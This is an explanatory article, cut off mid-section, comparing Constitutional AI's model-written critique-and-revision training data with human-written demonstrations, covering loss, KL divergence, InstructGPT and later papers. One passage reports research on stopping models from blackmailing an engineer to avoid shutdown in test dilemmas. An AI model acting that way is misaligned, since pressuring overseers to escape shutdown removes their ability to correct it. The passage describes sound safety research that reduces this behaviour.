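# Critique-and-revision data in Constitutional AI compared with human-written demonstrations

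## Two ways to write the answers a model learns from

Constitutional AI is a method for training chat assistants to avoid harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed it at the AI company Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). In the first stage, a language model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against written principles and rewrites them. The rewritten answers become examples for further training. The older way to get such examples is to pay people to write them.

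Training treats model-revised answers and human-written demonstrations the same way. But the model may assign them different probabilities before training, and those probabilities could have a large effect on fine-tuning.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A large language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the standard textbook account. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, called its output distribution.

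To generate an answer, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and two runs on the same prompt will usually give different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Bai and colleagues always sampled at temperature 1, so their training texts came from the writing model's unaltered distribution, including its unlikely choices.

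A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, mostly text from the internet, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments in French. Asked what a list does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options, like those in an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. An assistant is a model trained further so that, after a request, it gives most of the probability to answers.

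### What fine-tuning minimises

The simplest such training is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It takes pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$ of $N$ tokens, and adjusts the model to make the target more probable, token by token. The quantity it drives down is the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the prompt asks for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the target is "That would be illegal", with each word as one token. At the four positions, the model gives the target word probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented figures). The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.69, and their average, the loss, is 0.80. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2.24. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from 2.24 equally likely options.

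If a human writer ends the sentence with "trespass", to which the model gives a probability of 0.005, the loss rises to 1.96 and the perplexity to 7.07. That word also gets most of the correction. The model computes a raw score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities, and training pushes the target token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.995 for "trespass", compared with 0.5 for "illegal" and 0.2 for "be". Unfamiliar wording therefore has a large effect on training, whether or not the wording was the point of the example.

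A model with a low loss is not necessarily a good assistant. Ouyang and colleagues trained a model on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, but further passes still improved the ratings people gave the model's answers.

### Distance between two distributions

Perplexity scores one text, or one set of texts, against one model. To compare whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

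$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. For example, if every response to a harmful request is classed as either a refusal or a compliant answer, the training data might contain 99% refusals while the model refuses half the time. With the data first, D(data‖model) is 0.99 × log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.5), or 0.64. With the model first, D(model‖data) is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or 1.61. If the data contain only refusals, the first figure rises to just 0.69, while the second becomes infinite because the model gives half its probability to compliant answers, which never occur in the data.

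SFT minimises the KL divergence with the data first, D(data‖model). Lambert derives this in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on how developers train models after pretraining. The SFT loss (summed over the response, not averaged) equals this divergence plus the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied the data are. Training cannot change the entropy, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for any response in the data approaches zero, so the model has to give some probability to every response in the data.

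The decomposition has two consequences. First, a set of texts can have a low loss because it is close to the model's output distribution or merely because it is monotonous, and perplexity alone does not distinguish the two cases. Second, training data are useful only if they differ from what the model would have written anyway. When a model trains on unedited samples from its own output distribution, the divergence is already zero, so on average it learns nothing, and any change is sampling noise.

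Reinforcement learning, where the model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, uses the reverse order, with the model first. Lambert shows that when the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, maximising it is equivalent to minimising D(model‖target), where the target is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. This direction penalises the model only for responses it actually gives, so it can settle on a few good ones and ignore the rest. KL divergence is also used to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its earlier version, and that figure too is hard to interpret unless the direction is given.

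### How people wrote the answers for InstructGPT

The best-documented early use of human demonstrations, or target responses written by people, is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 series of instruction-following models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. A screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and which model outputs were better. The researchers also graded candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

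At the start the contractors wrote the prompts as well as the answers, because OpenAI's customers seldom sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. The resulting training set had 12,725 examples, 11,295 on the contractors' prompts and 1,430 on prompts from customers. The total overstates the amount of writing involved, because many prompts consisted of an instruction with some worked examples, and the researchers made several training examples out of one instruction by swapping the worked examples around. The answers were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 39 on the customers' prompts.

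The contractors had to infer what the user wanted and skip any task that was too unclear. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the answers reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. For all training data, the researchers ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluations and left teaching the model to refuse requests for later work.

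Evaluators preferred the model trained on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. But the InstructGPT demonstrations mostly answer ordinary requests and include few replies to dangerous ones, which limits their use for a comparison with Constitutional AI. Only 0.9% of the prompts in the demonstration set are labeled sensitive, though the labels are incomplete because the categories changed during the project. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT cited earlier research that had reduced harmful outputs by fine-tuning on a small curated set of human demonstrations.

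### A ranking is not an answer

Contractors for InstructGPT also ranked responses that models had written, a job that accounts of "human feedback" often confuse with writing demonstrations. They ranked between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts. Such a ranking is a preference label, which contains no text for a model to imitate. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses with high predicted scores. In the final step of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes every word of the responses. Preference labels can therefore only favour something a model has already written, without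 adding a person's vocabulary, sentence length and errors to the training text as demonstrations do.

For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used no human preference labels about harm, in which a crowdworker marks the better of two model responses. They kept such labels for helpfulness, 135,296 comparisons in all. Their main evaluations compared the new models with RLHF models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the final Constitutional AI assistant to assistants trained with human preference labels for harm, but this finding does not show how revised answers would compare with answers that people had written to the same harmful requests.

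### Whose text, and what it displaces

Reinforcement learning also distinguishes on-policy from off-policy data, where the "policy" is the model as a rule for choosing the next token. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model under training, in its current state. All other data are off-policy to some degree, including human demonstrations and responses from other models. A response that the same model wrote before training began starts out on-policy and becomes less so with every update.

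The known weakness of off-policy text is that the model learns to predict each token after a flawless beginning that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert cites a related result from imitation learning, the study of agents that copy an expert. If the learner errs at a small rate ε on the expert's path, its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². If the expert instead corrects the learner on the learner's own path, the growth can fall to εL. Lambert calls this an analogy for language models and not a guarantee, since the original result assumes a simple count of right and wrong actions.

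Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or safety behaviour after training on something new. InstructGPT showed this mildly. During the reinforcement learning stage, the model became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings for short passages and translating French into English. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back in reduced all of these declines, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty on D(new model‖old model) to keep the model close to its starting point. This lowered the reward considerably, and scores on the two reading comprehension tests never fully recovered. The result suggests that staying close to the old distribution may not prevent forgetting by itself, although it comes from reinforcement learning and not from SFT.

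Critique-and-revision data are hard to place on this scale because the model that wrote them was not the model trained on them. In the original work, a helpful-only model, which RLHF had made useful but not cautious, wrote the drafts, critiques and revisions. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions. The helpful-only model also had the draft, the critique and a principle in its context when it wrote each revision, while the trained model must learn to give the same answer from the request alone. The stated aim was to shift the distribution of responses easily, so that the later reinforcement learning would need less exploration.

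Lambert judges that synthetic generation has "largely won" over human writers for SFT data, but he mainly means answers from stronger models. A model that revises its own drafts has no stronger model supplying the answers, so it is an open question whether revised answers are closer than human demonstrations to what the trained model would already produce. If they are, fine-tuning might be more stable and preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. The trained model might equally pick up the generator's flaws, because text that resembles a model's own output can contain the same mistakes.

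## How Constitutional AI makes its critique-and-revision data

In the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, people supply a list of principles, a few worked examples and some of the harmful requests. Language models write everything else, including all the answers. Bai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

### One request, step by step

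The helpful-only model writes the drafts, critiques and revisions. Because it was not trained to avoid harm, it agrees to the wifi request and recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (an invented name).

A program then appends a critique request to the conversation, a fixed text that asks for specific ways in which the last response was harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. In this example, the model's critique is that getting into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program then appends a revision request, which asks for a rewrite without any such content. In its revision, the model calls the hacking an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble.

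The program then deletes everything between the user's request and the revision. This leaves a request followed by an answer, the same format as the original conversation, so the program can repeat the procedure with the revision in place of the draft. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on every prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results to produce a model they called SL-CAI.

In symbols, let $x$ be the request, $y_0$ the draft and $e$ the worked examples at the top of the generator's prompt. A principle is a pair of texts, a critique request $q$ and a matching revision request $r$. In round $i$ the program picks a principle, and the generator $G$ samples a critique $k_i$ and then a revision $y_i$:

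$$k_i \sim G(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{i-1}, q_i), \qquad y_i \sim G(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{i-1}, q_i, k_i, r_i)$$

The training pair is $(x, y_i)$, so SL-CAI's input is only the request, which is one of the six pieces of text in the generator's context for the revision.

The paper is inconsistent about which revisions went into training. Its introduction mentions only the final ones, while its method section includes the revisions from every round. The method section is more likely to be right, because Bai and colleagues also trained a series of models on the revisions "up to and including" the first, second, third and fourth. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* formalises the method with only the last revision as the training target. If all four are in the data, SL-CAI learns from four different answers to each harmful request, and later answers are not always better.

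### Sixteen principles, drawn at random

The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, using a process they describe as ad hoc. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general. Others are narrow, covering whether the response suits young children, whether it shows gender bias, or whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have said the same thing. Some of the critique requests presuppose a fault by calling for the strongest argument that the response was harmful.

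Before each round, the program draws one principle at random, independently of earlier draws. If all 16 principles are equally likely, about 67% of prompts get four different principles in four rounds, or (16 × 15 × 14 × 13)/16⁴, and about a third get some principle at least twice. About 23% get the principle about young children at least once.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how randomly drawn principles can affect successive revisions. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft recommends going at busy times and taking small items. The first revision replaces this with advice against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks. The second critique describes the new answer as "perfect", and the revision changes only a few words. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did,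 and the revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the program had drawn the children's principle. The last revision drops the legal point and ends with advice to be ethical and respectful towards others.

Nothing in the user's question suggests a child. But the training data leaves out the principle and the critique, so the fourth answer counts as a correct reply to the question alone, just as the first does. For any one request, SL-CAI therefore learns a mix of the answers that the different principles tend to produce. Bai and colleagues wanted variety because the reinforcement learning stage can only reward answers that the model sometimes gives, but it also means that some answers suit a different user.

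### Why the generator needed worked examples

The helpful-only model sometimes wrote a critique when prompted for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by few-shot prompting, in which they placed a few completed examples of the task at the top of the prompt so that the model would continue the pattern.

The paper prints five of these examples. Four concern harm, including a user who wants to burn down his house for the insurance money and another who wants to set fire to his boss's car. The fifth, added for diversity, is about the accuracy of an explanation of Mercury's orbit. In two of the five, the critique finds nothing wrong and the revision repeats the original answer word for word. Most of the critique requests encourage finding fault, so without an example of leaving a good answer alone, the generator might change every answer it gets.

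The examples also contain mistakes. According to the critique in the arson example, arson "should be condoned", an error for "condemned". There is no sign that it did any harm. Still, the researchers' wording affects the revisions most directly through the examples and the principles, because both were in the generator's context when it wrote.

### The training set

The requests came from red teaming, in which people try to get harmful output from a model. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 such prompts in earlier research. Bai and colleagues had a pretrained model write another 140,335 from examples, so a model wrote more than three quarters of the harmful requests as well as all the answers. Many of the prompts are partial conversations with several turns, and the procedure revises the assistant's latest reply.

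| Prompts | Number | Responses per prompt | Training responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, human-written | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
| Red-team, model-written | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
| Helpfulness, human-written | 135,296 | 2 unrevised samples | 270,592 |

The figures in the last column come from multiplication and assume that the researchers discarded nothing. They add up to about a million responses, 73% of which are revisions. The revisions outnumber InstructGPT's demonstrations by more than 57 to 1. Bai and colleagues trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data), with batches of 1,024 sequences and a constant learning rate half that of pretraining.

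The third row of the table contains no critiques or revisions. Crowdworkers wrote ordinary requests, and the helpful-only model answered each one twice. Bai and colleagues included these answers "to retain helpfulness as much as possible". The word "retain" is slightly misleading, because the pretrained model they were training had never been an assistant and had little such helpfulness to lose, so the ordinary answers had to teach it to be one. If the researchers had trained on the revisions alone, nearly every example would have paired a harmful request with some form of objection, and nothing in the loss would have discouraged the model from objecting to harmless requests too.

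The revisions teach the model the new behaviour on harmful requests, and the unrevised samples teach it the helpful-only model's ordinary behaviour, which it otherwise lacks. A good result for SL-CAI on ordinary requests is therefore evidence about the unrevised samples at least as much as about the critique-and-revision procedure.

### What happens to the scores with each revision

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with reward models of 52 billion parameters (52B), the size of their largest language models. They had trained these reward models on human preference labels, using comparisons about harmlessness for one, helpfulness for another and both for a third. They therefore used human labels about harm to evaluate the revisions, but not to produce them.

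On a set of red-team prompts, the harmlessness score and the combined reward model's score both rose with every revision from the first to the fourth, while the helpfulness score fell. Some of that fall is intended, because a reward model trained to favour helpful responses will tend to score an answer higher if it gives the user the burglary tips he asked for. A lower helpfulness score on harmful requests does not show that a model trained on the revisions would be worse at ordinary tasks.

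The steady rise in harmlessness also needs some caution, because Bai and colleagues warn that the scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions lie. When they read the texts, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. In the grocery example, for instance, the first revision already replaces tips for stealing with a referral to food banks, and the next three mostly rearrange the wording.

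Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness score, but the researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied answers. They report this greater variety as a finding in one of the paper's captions, but write in the main text that they did not study it quantitatively. The case for using 16 principles instead of a handful is based on reasoning about the later reinforcement learning, not on a measurement of the supervised data.

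### Do the critiques do anything?

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was necessary. They used the harmlessness reward model to score revisions written after a critique and direct revisions, which the model wrote without one.

For small models, writing a critique first generally raised the revision's score. For large models, revisions with and without a critique scored about the same, with at most a slight advantage for those with one. This is less surprising given that many of the 52B model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, such as a complaint that an answer omitted something it had plainly mentioned, though some were reasonable. The revisions that followed these critiques were still generally more harmless than the drafts.

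A likely explanation is that the revision request already specifies the content to remove, so a capable model can revise the draft without a critique. A weaker model may first need the critique to identify what is wrong. The test is not conclusive, because it used one reward model's score, and critiques could improve qualities that this score doesn't measure, such as how well an answer explains its objection.

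Bai and colleagues still kept the critiques for their main experiments because they thought critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it notice subtler harms. Their own finding that a critique can be wrong while the revision turns out well weakens the first reason, since it means the critique is a poor guide to why the model revised as it did.

### How SL-CAI compared with other models

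Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation. At each turn, a worker saw responses from two different models and picked the better one, judging either helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models.

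SL-CAI was more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. It was also more harmless than the helpful-only RLHF model that wrote its training data, but less harmless than a model trained by RLHF on human preference labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than both RLHF models.

In earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the model trained on their labels often gave only a stock refusal. This time, the researchers asked workers to prefer a response that explained its objection when two responses were equally harmless. They suspect that this lowered the harmlessness score of the model trained on the older labels. The revised answers used to train SL-CAI were rarely evasive, so the new instructions should have favoured it, but it still scored lower than the model trained on the older labels.

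The supervised stage produces SL-CAI, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning rather than the finished assistant. In the second stage, SL-CAI generates pairs of responses to harmful requests, and another model picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, which is then used to train SL-CAI further with reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant was significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and all the RLHF models, though it began to repeat stock phrases when trained too much. General praise for "Constitutional AI" usually refers to this second model, and much of its advantage comes from the reinforcement learning.

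### Which model is "the original model"?

According to the abstract of the Constitutional AI paper, the researchers sampled from an initial model, generated critiques and revisions, and fine-tuned "the original model" on the revised responses. This wording suggests that one model corrected itself and then learned from its corrections. That would be self-distillation, in which a model trains on responses it wrote with extra guidance in its prompt so that it later responds that way without the guidance.

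According to the method section, however, the pretrained model learned from the helpful-only model's text. Bai and colleagues had made their helpful-only models by applying RLHF directly to pretrained ones, so "the original model" is a fair description if it means the model that the helpful-only model was made from. But RLHF had changed the generator's output distribution. The pretrained model starts without the habit of complying with every request, so training doesn't have to undo it, but it also starts without the assistant's manner in which the revisions are written. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that models learn easily from text they wrote themselves has to allow for this mismatch between the two models.

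### No test against human-written answers

The human-feedback models in the paper learned from preference labels, so the comparison includes no model trained on human-written answers to harmful requests. The gap between SL-CAI and the human-feedback model also reflects a difference in method, because SL-CAI had only supervised fine-tuning while the human-feedback model had reinforcement learning.

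To compare revisions with demonstrations directly, researchers could have people write answers to a sample of the same red-team prompts. They would then fine-tune one copy of the pretrained model on those answers and another on an equal number of revisions, with the same helpfulness samples in both cases. Even a few thousand prompts would be informative, and a laboratory can afford to collect that many demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

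In their discussion of future work, Bai and colleagues expect that a small number of very good human demonstrations of the *reasoning*, such as well-argued critiques, could improve the method. These demonstrations would guide the generator, which would still write the answers.

### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which earlier used 16 short principles, released a new constitution for Claude, its family of assistants, on 21 January 2026. The new document explains the reasons behind the values it describes, while the previous one was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic states that Claude uses the constitution to make many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.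 Anthropic traces this practice to 2023, when it began training Claude with Constitutional AI, but its statement does not explain how Claude produces the responses.

Four months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a post from the company's alignment researchers, did describe one. The researchers wanted to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their most efficient training set consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote and improved the user's message, then drafted a reply with an added instruction in its prompt encouraging it to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then received the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the reply to fit that section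 as closely as possible.

The researchers then removed individual steps to see which ones mattered. With the full procedure, the fine-tuned model took the harmful action in about 1% of test scenarios. The rate was 2% without the step that improves the user's message, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without the final rewrite. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in their main experiments, had started at 22%, so training on unrevised replies reduced the rate very little.

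This is much stronger evidence for revision than anything in the 2022 paper, which reported no comparison between training on drafts and training on revisions. But it comes from one company's own tests, and the procedure differs from the original in several ways. The rewriting model works from a relevant section of a long document instead of a randomly drawn instruction, and the post describes reviewing and rewriting as a single step, with no separate critique for the generator to act on. The drafts were also far less compliant than those of a helpful-only model. The benefit might come mainly from having the right section of the constitution in the context, whether or not there is a draft to correct. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this when they say that newer models could potentially merge the drafting and rewriting steps.

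The roles of the models have also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data for these results, and the researchers also fine-tuned it in their main comparison, so the phrase "the original model" would be close to accurate here. The post reports that Anthropic has applied the post's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but doesn't break down how much each technique contributed to those models.

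Kutasov and colleagues also trained on synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave as the constitution describes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, train on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. They report that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of the intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. If so, the effect of a set of revised answers depends partly on what the model learned before training on them.

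### Recent models trained on revised answers

Outside Anthropic, Constitutional AI is best known for its second stage, which uses AI-made preference labels, but Lambert notes that methods from the first stage are now widely used to filter and generate training data. Bai and colleagues pointed out that these supervised methods might be particularly accessible because they need no reinforcement learning system. They meant this partly as a warning, since the same methods could train a model to behave badly.

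Among recent papers, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) copies the procedure most closely. It fine-tunes an open Mistral model for one epoch on prompts paired with revised answers. The first draft is already an attempt at safety, because its prompt asks for the "best safe answer", whereas Bai and colleagues started from a model that would comply with almost anything. The critique must list the required changes in a structured format. The revision prompt tells the model to use only that critique and does not include the principle, so a faulty critique should do more harm than in the original procedure, where the revision request repeated what to remove.

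*Reflect* (2026) used critique and revision to improve a model's answers while it was in use, and collected the improved answers as training data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 revised answers, fewer than one for every 400 that Bai and colleagues generated. They also used 1,364 pairs of an original and a revised answer for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another without a separate reward model. They left a text about the constitution in half of the supervised fine-tuning prompts so that the model would be trained both with and without guidance, because they planned to keep using the revision procedure on top of it.

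*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) uses revision to make training answers resemble what the trained model normally writes. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, first answered safety questions with constitutional prompts. The model under training then rewrote the selected answers in its own style, and the researchers resampled the results to match its usual response lengths. Bai and colleagues did not include this rewriting step. Adding it suggests that the researchers think the resemblance is useful, but doesn't show that it helps.

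In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), the model learns to write a draft, evaluate it against each principle and revise it within a single response. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on such responses, followed by reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues deleted the critique before training, but here the model learns to produce it, and a reader can inspect it. The prompts also include constitutions drawn at random from a large pool, which show the model which principles apply. SL-CAI's prompts never included this information.

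*Statutory AI* (2026) uses four rounds of critique and revision to moderate the answers of existing models, without any training. Two judge models scored the answers before and after, and by both sets of scores vulnerability fell by at least 42 percentage points. It fell by at least 52 points under a competing procedure based on legal norms. The four rounds evidently still improve answers, but these figures don't measure what a model would learn from the revised text.

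Training a model with a constitution does not necessarily involve revision. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, answer questions with the constitution in its prompt. They kept the answers and reasoning that agreed with the constitution and trained on them without the constitution in the prompt. The 2022 method also removes the guidance for training, but here there is no draft to revise. The supervised data in *Open Character Training* (2025) were 12,000 transcripts of a model reflecting on its own character or talking to itself. *Apertus* (2025) used another model to score answers from 1 to 9 for agreement with a Swiss charter, then trained its open model on the scores. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model aligned to a constitution from an open public project, but acknowledges that alignment to it "remains an aspiration rather than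 a solved problem".

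## Three views on who should write the training answers

Bai and colleagues never compared revisions with human answers to the same requests, so the case for either rests on general arguments and experiments with other kinds of training data. Some researchers think the model should write its own training answers. Others want a person or a stronger model to write or at least check them. A third group thinks who writes the answers matters less than how close they are to the model's current output, or how good they are. Few of these researchers were replying to one another, and most worked on arithmetic, code or general instructions, not harmful requests.

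### The case for letting the model write

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. The model gives a sound six-sentence answer, except that one sentence recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. A revision can delete that sentence and keep the other five. A contractor who writes an answer from scratch will probably choose a different order, length and tone. The training loss covers every token, so training on the contractor's answer also pushes the model towards the contractor's habits, which nobody intended to teach.

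Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, attribute forgetting to this kind of mismatch. They reason that the further the training answers are from a model's output distribution, the more its parameters must change to fit them, and the more its other abilities suffer. These include safety behaviour, which earlier studies had found fine-tuning can weaken even when the data are harmless. To reduce the mismatch, they show the model a reference answer, ask it to write its own response with that answer as a guide, and train it on the result.

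In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) call a text familiar to a model if it has low perplexity under that model, and argue that models learn better from familiar answers. They think answers from other language models are also familiar, because models train on overlapping text and may develop similar internal representations. This supports the approach in Constitutional AI, where one model wrote the revisions and another learned from them. But it also weakens the case for having a model write its own training answers, since a stronger model's answers might be almost as familiar and more often correct.

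The models in these two papers rewrite correct answers in their own style, so they only have to change the wording. In Constitutional AI, the generator must also supply the content. If a draft is harmful throughout, as in the wifi example, the revision can keep little of it.

Another argument for self-written answers is that they make it easier to change the goal of training. Bai and colleagues said they wanted, in part, to avoid collecting new human labels every time the objective changed. They had this problem with their older labels, which favoured evasive answers. With written principles, they could edit a sentence and run the generator again. Their argument was about preference labels, but it applies at least as well to demonstrations, since writing an answer takes a person longer than choosing between two.

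Bai and colleagues add that people can read a short list of principles but can't take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. A readable principle can still have unexpected effects, as the one about young children apparently did in the grocery example.

The supervised stage is also meant to shorten the later reinforcement learning. If a model explains its objection to a harmful request once in 10,000 responses (an invented figure), training has to sample about 10,000 responses to find one to reward. If supervised fine-tuning first raises the rate to one in ten, about ten samples are enough. Bai and colleagues describe this as getting the model "on-distribution". Human demonstrations can serve the same purpose, as they did for InstructGPT, so this argument supports having a supervised stage but favours self-written answers only because they are cheaper to produce in bulk.

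Critique-and-revision data depends on the model being a competent critic. Bai and colleagues expected critics to improve because larger models were better at identifying harmful responses. They wanted methods that would still work once people could no longer supervise everything an AI system does. For this, they said, the supervising model has to keep pace with the model it supervises and stay aligned with what people intend. They also acknowledged that more automation could make decisions harder to see.

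### The case for an outside author

The model that writes the draft also writes the critique. Suppose one draft in ten contains a false statement, and critiques catch 80% of faults overall (these figures are again invented). If critiques miss faults at random, 2% of the revisions will still contain a false statement. But if the false statements come from what the model learned in pretraining, its critiques will tend to miss them, and the figure could stay close to 10%. More rounds of revision would not help much, because each round uses the same model.

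A flaw can also survive because no principle mentions it. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and traced the trained model's endlessly repeated closing pleasantries to strings of emojis in the revisions. Zhang had taken the principles from Anthropic's list, which concerns harm, so even a perceptive critic would have had no instruction to remove harmless emojis. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of everything in the target, including any flaws left in the revision.

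Zhang concludes that small models may write too poorly to improve themselves, and proposes that a more advanced model clean up their revisions before fine-tuning. The small model would still write the answers, so the outside control would be modest.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued for careful human writing in *LIMA*. They proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and the cost of human writing is no longer a serious objection. Their training set had just 1,000 examples, most of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and they wrote 200 of the answers themselves in a uniform tone. They contrasted this with generating answers automatically, which they thought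 put quantity ahead of quality.

The researchers wrote full or partial refusals, with explanations, for the thirteen of their prompts that were toxic or malicious. The trained model still tended to give unsafe answers when a user's bad intent was only implied. A few good refusals may therefore teach a model how to refuse without teaching it to recognise everything it should refuse.

The hypothesis can also support the opposite conclusion. If a pretrained model can already give good answers, suitable instructions might be enough to draw them out, and nobody would need to write them. A single generator may also keep a uniform tone more easily than 40 contractors can. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews studies suggesting that much of what alignment training changes is stylistic, but it qualifies the hypothesis by arguing that reasoning ability may not be so superficial.

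People may also write poor answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that writing a detailed answer to every question is demanding, that writers may not know enough, and that they may have little incentive to do it well when a company collects answers in bulk. The same people may prefer long, detailed answers when they only have to choose between answers. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by doing the writing themselves, which they describe as laborious.

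A middle position is to have people write the criticism and let the model write the answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that models could use critiques to improve their own outputs, and described human feedback in ordinary language as a very promising way to teach them. Human criticism would address the model's blind spots and keep most of its wording, but someone would have to read every draft.

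### The case that authorship is secondary

A model can usually learn a new task in many ways that work equally well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that how much the model forgets depends on how far the solution it learns is from the starting model. They measure this distance as D(old model‖new model) on prompts from the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it samples the model's own answers and shifts probability towards the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards the answers in the dataset, however far they are from its own.

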